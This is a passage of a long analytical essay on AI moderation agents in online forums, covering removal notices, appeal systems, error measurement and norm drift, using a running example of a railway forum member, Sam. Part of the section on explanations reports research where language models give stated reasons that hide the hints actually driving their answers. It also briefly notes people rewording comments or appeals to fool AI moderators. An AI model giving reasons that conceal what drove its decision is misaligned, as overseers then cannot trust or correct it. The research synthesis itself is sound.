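Statistical patterns in old removals are a poor substitute for a stated norm. The score tables in *Decoding the Rule Book* show which phrases were associated with removal, but not what moderators objected to, so a person still has to work out the norm behind the pattern. A notice that only named a high-scoring phrase might accurately describe what triggered the model's decision, but the poster would learn nothing useful from it.

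Some unwritten practices would take only one sentence to explain. *Through the Looking Glass* (2020) examined over half a million removals from 204 subreddits. AutoModerator often removed newcomers' posts because they had too little karma, but the subreddits neither told them this nor mentioned the requirement in their rules.

The agent would best explain the removal of Sam's joke by stating the norm, acknowledging that it is unwritten, and including a few precedents. It should cite "be constructive" only if that rule would have justified the removal by itself.

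### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Even a clear, honest-sounding explanation may not describe what drove the model's decision, because a language model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when A was wrong. The explanations they generated supported the answer with arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

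Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found later in 2025 that models almost always reveal that they used a hint if using it takes several steps of reasoning. That is encouraging for complicated tasks, but a model may need only one step to judge an eight-word joke. Newer models may also disclose more than the ones in these experiments, but a forum can't assume so, especially if it runs a small model to save money.

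Human moderators also sometimes give reasons that weren't their real ones, but moderators can rerun an agent's decision with the facts changed. If the agent's stated reason for removing Sam's joke is that the target was a newcomer, they can submit the same joke with Lee, who isn't a newcomer, as the target. If the agent still removes it, the target's newcomer status probably didn't decide the case.

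Moderators can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as Sam's name or dialect. If that reverses the decision, the explanation left out something important. A model may give different answers to the same question, so they should run each version several times.

### An explanation that people can check

A useful notice would give Sam facts to check instead of a long argument from the model. It might contain the following:

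| Part | What Sam might receive | What it helps people check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or norm | "Tease friends, not newcomers (unwritten)" | Whether the forum really has this norm |
| Passage and context | The joke, with a note that the agent found no earlier contact between Sam and the newcomer | Whether the agent misread the joke or missed a fact |
| Precedents | Two similar jokes that moderators removed and one they kept | Whether the decision fits past practice |
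| Confidence | "Moderators upheld 17 of the last 20 removals like this" | How often the agent gets such cases wrong |
| Human involvement | "No moderator has read this comment yet" | Who made the decision |
| Appeal | A link, and the date by which a moderator will reply | Whether anyone answers in time |

The confidence figure comes from past reviews because models tend to be overconfident, as Hu found. A new forum won't have past reviews to draw on and should say so. The notice should claim that a moderator was involved only if the moderator has read the comment, since clicking on a suggested reason takes much less thought.

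Most people won't want all this, and the results on long messages are a reason not to force it on them. Sam's notice could open with the norm and the appeal link, and keep the rest behind a second link. (Platforms also have a legal duty to give reasons for removals in the European Union.)

### Whether detail helps rule-breakers

Many moderators worry that detailed reasons will teach people how to avoid detection. A moderator quoted in *AppealMod* (2023) thought the weakness of an automated system was that, after enough use, "other people kind of figure out what's going on." The risk is obvious with a keyword filter, since a spammer who learns which word triggered it can spell the word differently. Jhaver and colleagues advised against full transparency in 2019 because of this risk. The 13 moderators interviewed for *Through the Looking Glass* were divided on how open to be.

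Explaining the norm is less risky when the agent judges a comment's meaning. If Sam learns that the forum doesn't allow jokes that mock newcomers and stops making them, the explanation has worked. Someone determined to insult people can still reword a comment until the agent misses the insult, and showing them a confidence score that changed with every attempt would make this easier. Warnings during drafting carry the same risk, because people can keep trying without having a post removed.

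A forum can limit the risk by telling members which norm they broke and in which passage, while keeping private its keyword lists, live scores and methods of spotting spam accounts. The record of past reviews in Sam's notice is safer to share than a live score, because it doesn't change as Sam edits the joke.

Secrecy also harms members, mostly the honest ones. In the 2019 survey, 37% of those who wrote about their removal didn't understand the reason for it. The self-described trolls expected to lose their posts, and some just wanted to get a reaction before that happened.

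Moderators could give full explanations only to people who seem sincere, but they will sometimes misjudge who is. Someone they mistake for a spammer has the greatest need to know what the agent got wrong, and should at least be told which norm the agent applied and how to reach a person who can see the full record.

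## How appeals work and what an AI moderator changes

Reaching a person helps only if that person can and will change the decision. In an appeal, a member asks a moderator to review a decision and possibly reverse it. Some members argue that the decision was a mistake. Others accept that it was right but say they have learned from it and should be allowed back.

Platforms design their appeals mainly to correct errors. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of trust and safety professionals, puts correcting erroneous decisions "first and foremost" among the purposes of an appeal. Volunteer moderators spend much of their time on a different kind of appeal, deciding whether to readmit someone who did break a rule. An appeal system that is good at deciding whom to readmit can be bad at finding mistakes, which is a problem if an AI moderator makes many of them.

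### How Discord servers hear appeals

*Mapping Community Appeals Systems* (Lee, Doan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a community appeal. It draws on interviews with 17 moderators of Discord servers with over 1,000 members each, nine in groups of three and eight individually. Most of the servers were about games, fandoms or online personalities.

An appeal starts with the notice of a penalty, which a bot usually sends to the member in a private message with instructions for appealing. Some people never read it, and others give up on the server. Small servers take appeals by direct message, email or online form. Large ones often set up a second Discord server just for appeals, where moderators can talk to the banned member and follow each other's cases. A separate server can also hide the moderators' names. One team stopped using an online form partly because people sent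 abuse through it.

Nearly every server asked why the member was penalised and why the moderators should accept the appeal, and many also asked what the member would do differently. The bot has usually already given the reason, so the first question mainly tests whether the member sees that the behaviour was wrong.

The moderators then look up the offending message, the conversation around it, the member's earlier penalties and any notes left by whoever acted. If something is unclear, they can ask the member, which is why one moderator opposed relying on forms.

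Moderators give a lot of weight to when an appeal is made. On some servers, they reject appeals made within a cooling-off period, such as two weeks. One moderator said that people who appeal right away essentially never succeed, and another took an instant apology as a sign that the person had hoped to get away with it. Moderators don't always enforce the waiting period, because staff also make mistakes and may ban someone in retaliation.

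Moderators also treat a long appeal as evidence of effort. They look for understanding, sincerity and a commitment to change, and several said they relied on a "gut feeling" developed with experience. They reject people who refuse to show regret. For a few offences, such as sharing child sexual abuse material, no apology is enough.

On most of the servers, moderators discuss appeals as a group. They consider whether the penalty was proportionate, how they handled similar cases and whether anyone is biased. Some servers exclude the moderator who imposed the penalty, because people don't like reversing themselves, and some exclude moderators who are friends with the member appealing. If the team can't agree, the server's administrator almost always decides. Members don't see the discussion, but they often get reasons, especially when the appeal is refused.

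This is a more careful process than many people would expect from volunteers, and it gives members much of the voice and neutrality that Tyler considered important. It has worked well for some members, including one who returned from a ban after a successful appeal and later joined the moderation team. But the evidence comes only from moderators who already ran appeals systems. Lee and colleagues didn't interview members whose appeals had failed, and their interviews can't show how many of the original penalties were mistakes. The process also offers little reassurance to members with complaints about the administrator, who has the final say.

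A few moderators suspected that people had used AI to write their appeals, but they weren't very worried because the appeals they noticed were generic and easy to reject. However, a moderator who misses a well-edited AI appeal will remember it as sincere. People can also be wrongly suspected of using AI, as has happened on r/AskHistorians. Someone who uses a chatbot to apologise in a second language may be just as sorry as someone who doesn't.

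### Making people work for an appeal

Reddit requires moderators to let members appeal a ban. A banned member can write an appeal in one sentence, but moderators may then spend much longer reading the member's history and asking questions. *AppealMod* describes a system that shifts some of this work to the member. A bot replies to the appeal with a link to a form and hides the conversation from moderators until the member completes the form.

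The form asks people what they did and why, how they will avoid doing it again, and which rule they broke. It then shows them five comments and asks which ones the community should allow. Half of those who finished took less than five minutes. A human moderator makes the final decision.

The team tested the system on r/pics for four months in 2022, randomly assigning each person who appealed a ban to the usual process or the new one.

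| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic first messages that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form saved moderators work, since they saw 70% fewer appeals and far less abuse, and they wanted to keep using it for all ban appeals. They answered 80% of the appeals they saw from the form group, compared with 60% under the usual process. But the chance that a person appealing would hear from a human fell from 60% to 24%, because 311 people abandoned the form and never reached a moderator.

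It is less clear whether the form deterred people who deserved to succeed. The success rate was 11.0% without the form and 9.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few successful appeals, the experiment can't rule out a serious effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 2.5 percentage points to a fall of about 5.5, which would halve the number of successful appeals.

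*AppealMod*'s data don't establish its conclusion that the people who gave up were either insincere or toxic. Of the 311 who gave up, 259 had written a first message that the team's software did not classify as toxic, and nobody checked whether their bans were justified.

The team did find that people with stronger appeals were more likely to finish. It trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the first message. When the predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of completing the form were about 40% higher. But the model had learned which appeals were usually granted by r/pics moderators, who told the team they favoured people who apologised or explained themselves. An innocent person who wrote "I didn't do anything" might well have received a low score.

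The questions are awkward for an innocent person. One asks the member to "describe the rule you broke in your own words", which someone who broke no rule can't truthfully do. In an earlier pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned. The team responded by asking people to copy the reason from their ban message. This helps people who overlooked the message, but not those who were given a wrong reason.

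The form may also have put off people who find it hard to write in English. The team had no information about who gave up, so it couldn't check. As a simple safeguard, moderators could read a random tenth of the abandoned appeals. On r/pics, that would have meant about 31 appeals in four months, or about two a week.

The experiment ended before the release of ChatGPT. A person can now paste the questions into a chatbot and get thoughtful, remorseful answers in seconds, so a completed form is weaker evidence of sincerity than it was in 2022. The form would still stop people who won't do even that, but an honest person who writes their own answers may now look worse than a troll who uses a chatbot.

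### What members want from an appeal

Moderators designed these systems largely around their own needs. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes nine workshops with 33 users from groups that had often had trouble with platforms' moderation: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. In each workshop, participants discussed a real case, such as a mother whose Facebook post about a racist insult to her children disappeared within 20 minutes, and then designed a better system.

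Participants repeatedly said they wanted three things. The first was representation, meaning that people who understood their community should have a say in decisions. They suggested randomly chosen juries, elected boards and trusted users who could tell a real problem from "a mistake in the algorithm". They also noted that a majority could outvote the minority whose speech was at issue, that the keenest volunteers might be the most extreme, and that reviewing disturbing posts is unpleasant.

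They also wanted better communication. Some asked for a phone or video call with a moderator, and others wanted help making their case, since people often don't know what a reviewer will consider relevant. This fits an older survey by Myers West, cited in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), in which the 230 people who had appealed platform decisions reported difficulties with the process. Third, they wanted compassion, which people seldom expect from a large company but might reasonably hope to find in a forum they have belonged to for years.

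A better appeal process may not make a decision feel fair. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people feel more in control or see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy.

That result is discouraging, but the test was harsh. *AppealMod* points out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. They rated only appeals they had lost. Pan and colleagues had similarly found that people cared much more about whether they agreed with a decision than about who made it. A fairer test would include people who appealed and won.

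The participants' written responses are at least as useful as their ratings. Many participants disputed the decision itself, but some objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency or the whole idea of moderating such content. If the only question on an appeal form is "why should we unban you?", users have no good place to raise those objections.

### Apology as a remedy

Most appeals involve only the member and the moderators, although someone else may have been hurt. Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, built ApoloBot, a Discord bot that includes that person. It draws on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm through contact between the people involved instead of relying on punishment alone.

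A moderator starts by muting the offender and telling the bot who was harmed. The bot privately asks the harmed person whether they want an apology. If they do, it invites the offender to write one. A moderator checks that the apology is appropriate before the bot passes it on. If the harmed person accepts it, the moderator can lift the mute early. If anyone declines or time runs out, the mute lasts its full length.

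Of the 16 moderators that Doan and Seering interviewed, six installed the bot for four weeks and only two found cases to use it on. Both thought it was helpful. One noticed that people who had apologised went back to talking normally, while people given an ordinary mute tended to stay unfriendly. Two moderators' impressions can't show that the apologies caused this, and the researchers didn't interview the people who gave or received the apologies.

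The interviews are more useful as a guide to where apology might work. Moderators thought it suited jokes that came across as offensive and arguments that turned into insults, especially between people who knew each other slightly. They didn't think it suited scams or publishing someone's address. They also worried that asking for an apology and never getting a reply could hurt a harmed person more than not asking.

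Sam's joke under the newcomer's first layout is close to the ideal case, but an AI moderator still shouldn't start the process without a person's approval. If the newcomer is Sam's brother and laughed at the joke, the bot would be asking him whether he wanted an apology for it. Members may also distrust the bot. On one server, a rumour spread that ApoloBot was collecting everything people wrote, and some members kept resisting the bot after the moderators corrected the rumour.

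### When the first decision was a machine's

An AI moderator is likely to repeat a mistake many times. Suppose it misreads a harmless phrase and wrongly removes 40 comments in a month, and one author in ten appeals. Four different moderators might each get one of those appeals and restore the comment without investigating further. Every appeal would have been decided correctly, but the other 36 comments would still be missing.

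Similarly, when Facebook required people to use their real names, its automated system suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Lance Brown Eyes got the name restored. But Facebook changed its process only after people went to the press. A successful appeal against an AI moderator should therefore prompt a search for other members with the same problem, whether or not they have complained.

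Reviewers should also be less sceptical of appeals when the moderator has a high error rate. The r/pics moderators granted about one ban appeal in ten. In the test of language models on Bluesky posts, 15 of the 33 posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged were acceptable. If a community removed everything the model flagged, and users appealed at the same rate whether or not they had broken a rule, 45% of appeals would deserve to succeed. The true figure will vary between communities, but moderators who are used to refusing nine appeals in ten would have to grant more of them.

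An AI moderator also makes it harder for reviewers to find out what happened. On Discord, they can ask the moderator who imposed the penalty. If they ask a language model, its stated reason may not be the real one, and if the platform has updated the model since the removal, they will be asking a different system. They therefore need a saved record of what the agent received, the instructions it followed and the model version.

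One advantage of an AI moderator is that nobody has to admit a mistake when its decision is reversed. Moderators seem quite willing to overrule software. In most of the disputes that Alipour and colleagues studied, a person restored something a bot had removed. But whoever wrote the agent's instructions may feel protective of them, so a community that excludes the original moderator from appeals should probably have someone other than the writer hear complaints about those instructions.

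The biggest change concerns remorse. Remorse is a sensible test for someone who insulted people and wants to come back, but it works against a member who did nothing wrong, because saying so looks just like a guilty member's refusal to accept responsibility. Prisoners who maintain their innocence face the same problem at parole hearings, where they can either tell the truth and seem unrepentant or confess to something they didn't do.

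The other signals that Discord moderators use are just as misleading here. Someone who appeals within minutes may be guilty and still angry, but innocent people also have no reason to wait. If they have to sit out a two-week cooling-off period, the wrongful removal lasts two weeks longer. Length isn't a sign of merit either, because an appeal as short as "That's my brother" can be complete.

Human moderators also get appeals from people who have nothing to apologise for. On Discord, they often hear from people whose accounts were hacked. A server that bans a few people a week can treat these cases as exceptions, but once an agent is removing posts all day, a separate way to report mistakes becomes essential.

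### Who should hear the appeal

In the simplest design, a person hears every appeal. This gives members the human contact many of them ask for, and a human moderator can notice things that nobody thought to put in a form. *Designing for Contestation* quotes the legal scholar Marco Almada, who considers effective access to human intervention the "bare minimum" for a contestable system.

For a small community, this is the best choice. Even r/pics received only about seven ban appeals a day during the experiment. But removals are much more common than bans. If an agent removed 1,000 comments a day and 5% of their authors appealed, moderators would have 50 appeals to read. At five minutes each, that is more than four hours of unpaid work a day. Tired reviewers will start approving whatever the agent did, especially if they see its reasons first.

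In a second design, an AI sorts the appeals and a person decides them. The AI could find the original thread, identify the disputed fact, put urgent cases first, and group appeals that seem to have the same cause. Grouping would help with the 40 missing comments, since one moderator would see all four complaints together instead of four moderators seeing one each.

An AI model that sorts appeals may in effect decide some of them. An appeal at the bottom of a long queue may never get an answer, even though no one rejected it. A model that misread a joke may also misread the appeal about it, and then give the moderator a confident summary of the wrong issue. A community can reduce both risks by letting the model reorder appeals but never close them, and by showing moderators the member's own words before the summary. Every appeal should also have a deadline that doesn't depend on its rank.

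In the third design, a second AI decides the appeal. It could answer in seconds at any hour, which matters to someone who needs help from a support group that night. It could also consider facts the first model didn't have, such as the relationship between Sam and the newcomer, and it wouldn't get tired or take abuse personally.

But a second AI is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent has wrongly removed 100 posts and all their authors appeal. If the second model misjudges 20% of them, independently of the first, it restores 80. If instead the two models share a blind spot that covers half of the posts, and the second misjudges 20% of the rest, it restores only 40. Two models from different companies may still share a blind spot, because they learned from much of the same text and have the same instructions from the moderators.

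People may also find such an appeal hard to accept. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts on those platforms, and likens their experience to facing an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". Appealing was especially hard for transgender people and sex workers, whose posts automated systems may already be more likely to misjudge. The platforms' systems differ from a modern language model given a community's own instructions, so the details may not carry over, but the complaint about having no one else to turn to probably would.

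A mixed design seems better than any of the three alone. A second AI could restore a post immediately if it found a mistake, but only a person could refuse an appeal. Most wrongly removed posts would then come back quickly, and no one would be ruled against by two AIs in a row. But people would write appeals designed to fool the second AI. A community should therefore not let it restore posts that could do real damage if restored wrongly, such as one that seems to contain a home address, and should have a person hear every appeal against a long suspension or a ban.

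### One appeal, three routes

Suppose the railway forum has now published its norm against teasing newcomers, and Sam has already had one warning. On Friday evening, Sam jokes about gluing with feet under another newcomer's layout. The agent hides the comment and suspends Sam for 30 days, which is the penalty the moderators chose for a second breach. Sam's appeal would then go through these steps:

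1. **Notice.** Sam learns which norm the agent applied, that it found no earlier contact between Sam and the newcomer, and where to appeal. The suspension doesn't block the appeal page.
2. **Choice of route.** Before asking anything else, the form offers "I did not break the norm", "The norm is wrong" and "I have changed". Sam can choose more than one.
3. **Receipt.** Sam gets a copy of the appeal and a promise that a person will reply by Sunday evening.
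4. **File.** Software collects the comment, the thread, the agent's saved record, Sam's earlier warning and any similar removals from that month.

What happens next depends on the route.

If Sam chooses "I did not break the norm", Sam only has to explain what the agent got wrong, with no waiting period or question about regret. Sam writes that the newcomer is a brother who joined last week. A moderator who didn't write the agent's instructions reads this explanation and the comment before looking at the agent's reasons, then confirms the relationship with the brother. The moderator restores the comment, ends the suspension, removes the breach from Sam's record and tells Sam that the forum made a mistake.

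The moderator then checks six other removals in which the agent treated two people as strangers because it had found no earlier conversation between them. In two of them, the people turn out to be friends from a local railway club. The moderator restores both comments, though neither author had appealed.

The moderator might not have believed Sam. In that case, Sam could ask for a second opinion from two members and another moderator, none of whom had dealt with the case. That would provide some of the representation that people asked for in the workshops, without putting every joke to a vote. (Sam may also have a legal right to complain beyond the forum.)

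In a **"The norm is wrong"** appeal, Sam admits to teasing a stranger but argues that newcomers would settle in faster if regulars treated them like everyone else. A moderator hearing one appeal shouldn't rewrite the norm for the whole forum, so the comment stays hidden for now. The moderator passes the argument to the thread where members discuss rules, leaving out Sam's name if Sam prefers. Sam doesn't have to apologise for this view, and holding it doesn't count against any later request to return. If the forum changes the norm, the moderators review Sam's suspension too.

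**"I have changed"** is the route the Discord questions were written for. Sam explains what happened, why it might have upset a newcomer and what will be different next time. A short wait is reasonable here, because a promise made after a week means more than one made in the first five minutes. If the newcomer wants an apology, a moderator can arrange one, but Sam's return shouldn't depend on whether the newcomer forgives Sam. Several moderators then discuss whether 30 days is still proportionate. They may let Sam back after ten days and keep the breach on record.

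Sam might take both the first route and the third, saying something like "I don't think I broke the norm, but if I did, I'm sorry". The moderators should decide whether Sam broke the norm before they read the apology. Otherwise, they could treat the apology as the main evidence that Sam broke it.

If nobody has replied by Sunday evening, the suspension pauses until someone does. The comment can stay hidden a little longer, but Sam shouldn't be kept out of the forum because the moderators had a busy weekend.

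## How corrections reach the agent and change the norms

Sam's comment and the two jokes between friends from the railway club are visible again. But the agent hasn't changed, so it will hide the next joke between siblings for the same reason.

Moderators already have to correct mistakes made by keyword filters, but they have more options with an AI moderator. *ModSandbox (2022)* describes how Reddit moderators dealt with AutoModerator's mistakes by approving posts by hand, or by updating the rule as an afterthought.

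### What a reversal can change

| Change | In Sam's case | Who should be able to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the post | Sam's joke reappears | Any moderator hearing the appeal |
| Re-examine similar removals | Two more jokes reappear | Any moderator, with software doing the search |
| Add a precedent | The agent gets an example of a joke between brothers, marked "keep" | Two moderators together |
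| Rewrite the instruction | If the agent finds no earlier contact between two people, it asks a moderator instead of treating them as strangers | The whole team, after a test on old posts |
| Change the norm | Regulars may tease newcomers too | Members, in the thread where they discuss rules |

The more people a change affects, the more people should have a say in it. Restoring a joke hardly affects anyone but Sam and the people in the thread, while a new norm applies to everybody.

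The right correction also depends on what caused the mistake. In Sam's case, the forum's norm was fine and the agent interpreted the words correctly, but it had no way to tell that the newcomer was Sam's brother. A precedent about brothers wouldn't help much, because the agent still couldn't tell who is related to whom. The moderators should rewrite the instruction instead.

If the agent misread a phrase, adding a precedent is better than rewording the instruction. In Lu and colleagues' system, a precedent affects only new posts that closely resemble it. A reworded instruction applies to every post, and even a minor change in wording can alter decisions unrelated to the appeal. *ModSandbox* proposes predicting a rule's errors before switching it on, which is just as sensible for an instruction to a language model.

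The agent shouldn't turn successful appeals into precedents by itself. If it did, a group of friends could keep appealing over borderline insults until a lenient moderator granted a few appeals, and each success would loosen enforcement for the whole forum.

Changing the norm is the hardest to organise, because members of most communities have no vote. According to *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, complaints can lead moderators to revise a rule, and some moderators have relaxed strict rules or removed discriminatory colleagues after their communities began to shrink. By then people have already left, but appeals on the "The norm is wrong" route could provide an earlier warning. One such appeal is one person's opinion, but ten from different people in two months would be a good reason to reopen the discussion.

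### The mistakes nobody appeals

All of these corrections start with a reversal, and most wrongful removals never lead to one. Suppose the railway forum's agent removes 1,000 comments and 100 of the removals are wrong. If 10% of the people whose comments it wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do:

- 100 × 10% = 10 justified appeals
- 900 × 2% = 18 unjustified appeals

The moderators get 28 appeals and should grant at most 10. If they grant 10, dividing reversals by removals suggests that the agent is wrong 1% of the time, but the true rate is 10%. Dividing reversals by appeals gives 36%, which is far too high. Neither figure measures the agent's error rate, because both depend on who appeals. If the forum hid the appeal link and half as many people found it, there would be five reversals, and the agent would seem to have improved.

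Reversals are still useful as a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that this minimum holds however unrepresentative the people who appeal are. The three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, but the mathematics is simple:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − e) × reversals

Here e is the share of reversals that didn't correct a real mistake, such as those that moderators granted out of goodwill. If the forum had promised an error rate of at most 0.5%, ten reversals in 1,000 removals would show that it had broken the promise, unless at least half of them corrected no real mistake. The moderators wouldn't need to wait for late appeals, since these can only increase the number of reversals. But if the forum had promised at most 5%, ten reversals wouldn't show that it had broken the promise, even though the true error rate is twice the promised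 limit.

For the calculation to work, the moderators have to match each reversal to the month of the removal, not the month of the appeal. Otherwise, reversals of removals from a busy May could be counted in a quiet June and make June look much worse than it was. The moderators also need to leave out second chances, such as letting a member return after an apology, because these don't correct mistakes.

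Agarwal and colleagues would exclude Sam's case because the moderator had evidence that the agent lacked, and they treat a ruling on new evidence as a new decision. This makes sense for testing whether a system followed its policy. But Sam still lost a comment that the norm allowed, so the forum should report such cases separately.

To find the mistakes that nobody appealed, the moderators have to check removals themselves. If they check 200 of the 1,000 removals at random, they will find about 20 wrong ones. They could then estimate, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is between roughly 6% and 14%. They could also restore those comments, about twice as many as the appeals did. A sample of 50 would take a quarter of the time but give a range about twice as wide.

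The sample should include some comments that stayed up, and the moderators shouldn't see which ones the agent removed, since reviewers tend to agree with a decision they have already seen. The moderators may also share the agent's mistakes. If all five moderators think harmless slang is rude, they will uphold its removal in the check and on appeal, and both figures will look better than they should. Asking a few members to judge the same sample would help.

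In a study of Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that the platform had labelled as harmful or adult, chosen evenly from nine categories, and disagreed with about 16% of the labels. They also checked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and judged 35% to be violations that the platform had missed.

Checking comments that resemble past removals would suit a small forum. Violations are so rare that 200 random comments might include only a handful, while the same number of comments resembling past removals should include many more. Moderators can't use the result to estimate how many violations the agent misses overall, because they chose the comments for being suspicious.

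### What a community should publish

Members can judge the agent's record only if they see more than the number of successful appeals. The railway forum's report for May might look like this:

| Figure | Example | What it helps members notice |
|---|---|---|
| Removals by the agent, and how many were open to appeal | 1,000, all open to appeal | Few reversals because few people were allowed to appeal |
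| Appeals, and how many are still unanswered | 28, none unanswered | A backlog |
| Reversals of mistakes, by month of removal | 10 | The minimum number of wrongful removals |
| Random check of removals | 20 of 200 wrong (about 6% to 14%) | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| The same check, by norm | Spam: 4 of 120 wrong; teasing: 16 of 80 wrong | An average that hides one bad rule |
| Random check of comments left up | 2 of 100 broke a norm | An agent that makes few wrongful removals because it removes very little |
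| Changes to the agent | One new precedent, one edited instruction, a new model on 14 May | The reason why enforcement changed |

The breakdown by norm is probably the most useful line. An overall error rate of 10% might not alarm anyone, but the agent is wrong in 3% of spam cases and 20% of teasing cases. The moderators could leave it in charge of spam and judge teasing themselves.

The forum should announce its target for wrongful removals before the month begins, because moderators who set the target afterwards can always choose one they have already met. A very small community may need to combine several months of figures so that nobody can identify the person behind a single removal for harassment.

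### Whether moderators lose their skill

Corrections also depend on having people who can recognise a mistake. Neumann and colleagues argue that AI moderation will gradually leave communities without them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Moderators who stop judging cases lose expertise, so the community becomes worse at revising its own rules.
2. Moderators reword the rules to prevent the model from misinterpreting them, until the rules cover only what the model can apply.
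3. Norms then change as models change, instead of changing only when the community does.

The paper concludes that models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their deliberation. It has no field data of its own, so its premises have to be tested against other research.

The first premise is plausible. *Practicing Moderation* (Cullen and Kairam, 2022) treats community moderation as "reflective practice", meaning work that people learn by doing it and thinking about what they did. The Discord moderators who relied on a gut feeling about appeals said that it came with experience, which reading a monthly report does not provide.

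But the best field evidence suggests the opposite. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* examined 156 subreddits and found that volunteers did 20.9% more policing after their communities adopted bots, particularly under subjective rules. In larger communities they also gave more explanations and suggestions, and volunteers were more likely to stay on as moderators. *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, an earlier version of the study, found that the increase was mainly in communities with many users and detailed guidelines.

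This suggests that automation does not simply make volunteers redundant. However, moderators often adopt a bot because their community is growing, and growth alone would give them more to do. The statistical analysis may not have fully separated the bot's effect from that of growth.

The bots were also older tools that left most subjective judgements to people. When a filter handles spam, moderators have more time to decide what counts as rude, but if a language model handles rudeness as well, they may have much less left to practise on. The study therefore shows that automation doesn't have to erode moderators' skill, but it leaves open whether language models will.

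New moderators may be most at risk, because they usually start with easy cases. If the agent takes those, their first decision might be whether "just print it" is constructive, which the experienced moderators disagree about. The random check would help by regularly giving everyone ordinary cases to judge.

Defenders of AI moderation reply that moderators with less routine work will have more time to deliberate. Many moderators would like that, and those whom Abonizio and colleagues studied wanted summaries of past decisions in similar cases and didn't want the coaching of members automated. But in the study of the 156 subreddits, the time saved seems to have gone into more moderation. That study measured policing, explanations and suggestions, but not whether anyone spent longer discussing the rules.

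### Whether rules bend to fit the model

In *Reddit mods*, Scott reports a complaint that gives some sign of the pressure the second premise describes. One moderator said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. That team could leave the other six to people or rewrite them until the tool could enforce them, and a tired team might well choose to rewrite.

Rewording an instruction doesn't necessarily change the norm. "Be constructive" can stay on the railway forum's rules page while the agent works from two pages of definitions and exceptions. The danger is that moderators will later start to settle arguments by quoting the definitions. Another danger is that some rules will drop out of use. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions on the 1,000 labelled posts. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules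 were never cited by either model. Some of those rules probably didn't apply to any of the posts, and a model's citations may not show what drove its decision. Still, a moderator who saw a list of the uncited rules might be tempted to delete them.

Before language models, keyword filters may have pushed communities towards rules that software could check, such as a ban on titles without a question mark or a minimum karma score, though moderators might have wanted those rules anyway. A forum that once banned a list of insults because its filter couldn't recognise contempt can now ask a model to look for contempt. Language models may therefore free some rules from the limits of older software, though they also impose limits of their own.

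Those limits are harder to see than a list of banned words. If moderators drop a rule because a model kept misapplying it, members may never learn why.

A related reply is that AI moderators log every decision, which makes norms easier to debate. *Decoding the Rule Book* supports this, since it found patterns in removal records that no written rule mentioned. The railway forum's members could debate teasing much better with 80 real cases in front of them, but they would need access to those cases. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance (2024)* notes that researchers who want records of moderators' actions on Reddit need separate permission from each community's moderators.

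### When a new model changes the enforcement

The third premise has the strongest evidence, at least for its first half. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions? (2025)* found that successive versions of the same model could give different opinions in response to the same prompt. It warns that providers often change their models without much explanation, and names content moderation as a task that needs stability.

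*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues (2025)* tracked how often models refused to respond on social issues. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and its GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Refusals also changed over time in ways that nobody had documented, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a policy change, another system update or chance was responsible. The study measured refusals to write something, which is different from judging someone else's post.

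The Bluesky test more closely resembles actual moderation. Under the same policy, GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged more than twice as many random posts as Gemini 3.5, so a platform that switched from Gemini to GPT could double its wrongful removals without changing its rules.

Most decisions would stay the same under a new model, however. Majumdar and colleagues found that models usually gave the same post the same label. One recurring disagreement was over rudeness, where Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. When they disagreed, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. So the decisions most likely to change with a new model may include those on which communities differ most. A new model might decide Sam's case quite differently, though it would probably treat spam much as the old one did.

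A forum can catch many of these changes by testing a new model as it would test a reworded prompt, on a fixed set of old cases that includes reversed removals and close calls. If the old and new models disagree on 4% of 500 cases, moderators have only 20 comments to read. Moderators could run a similar test with Rules Hub's preview if Reddit told them before changing the model. A forum that runs an open model on its own server can keep the old one, but then it misses the new model's improvements.

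There is less evidence for the second half of the premise, that members' norms will follow. They could, because people learn what a forum allows partly from what stays up. If a stricter model removed teasing for six months, newcomers would reasonably conclude that teasing wasn't welcome, and regulars might get out of the habit. But members might complain, and moderators might correct the instruction within a week. Nobody seems to have followed a community through a change of model to see which happens.

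### Whether models should only assist

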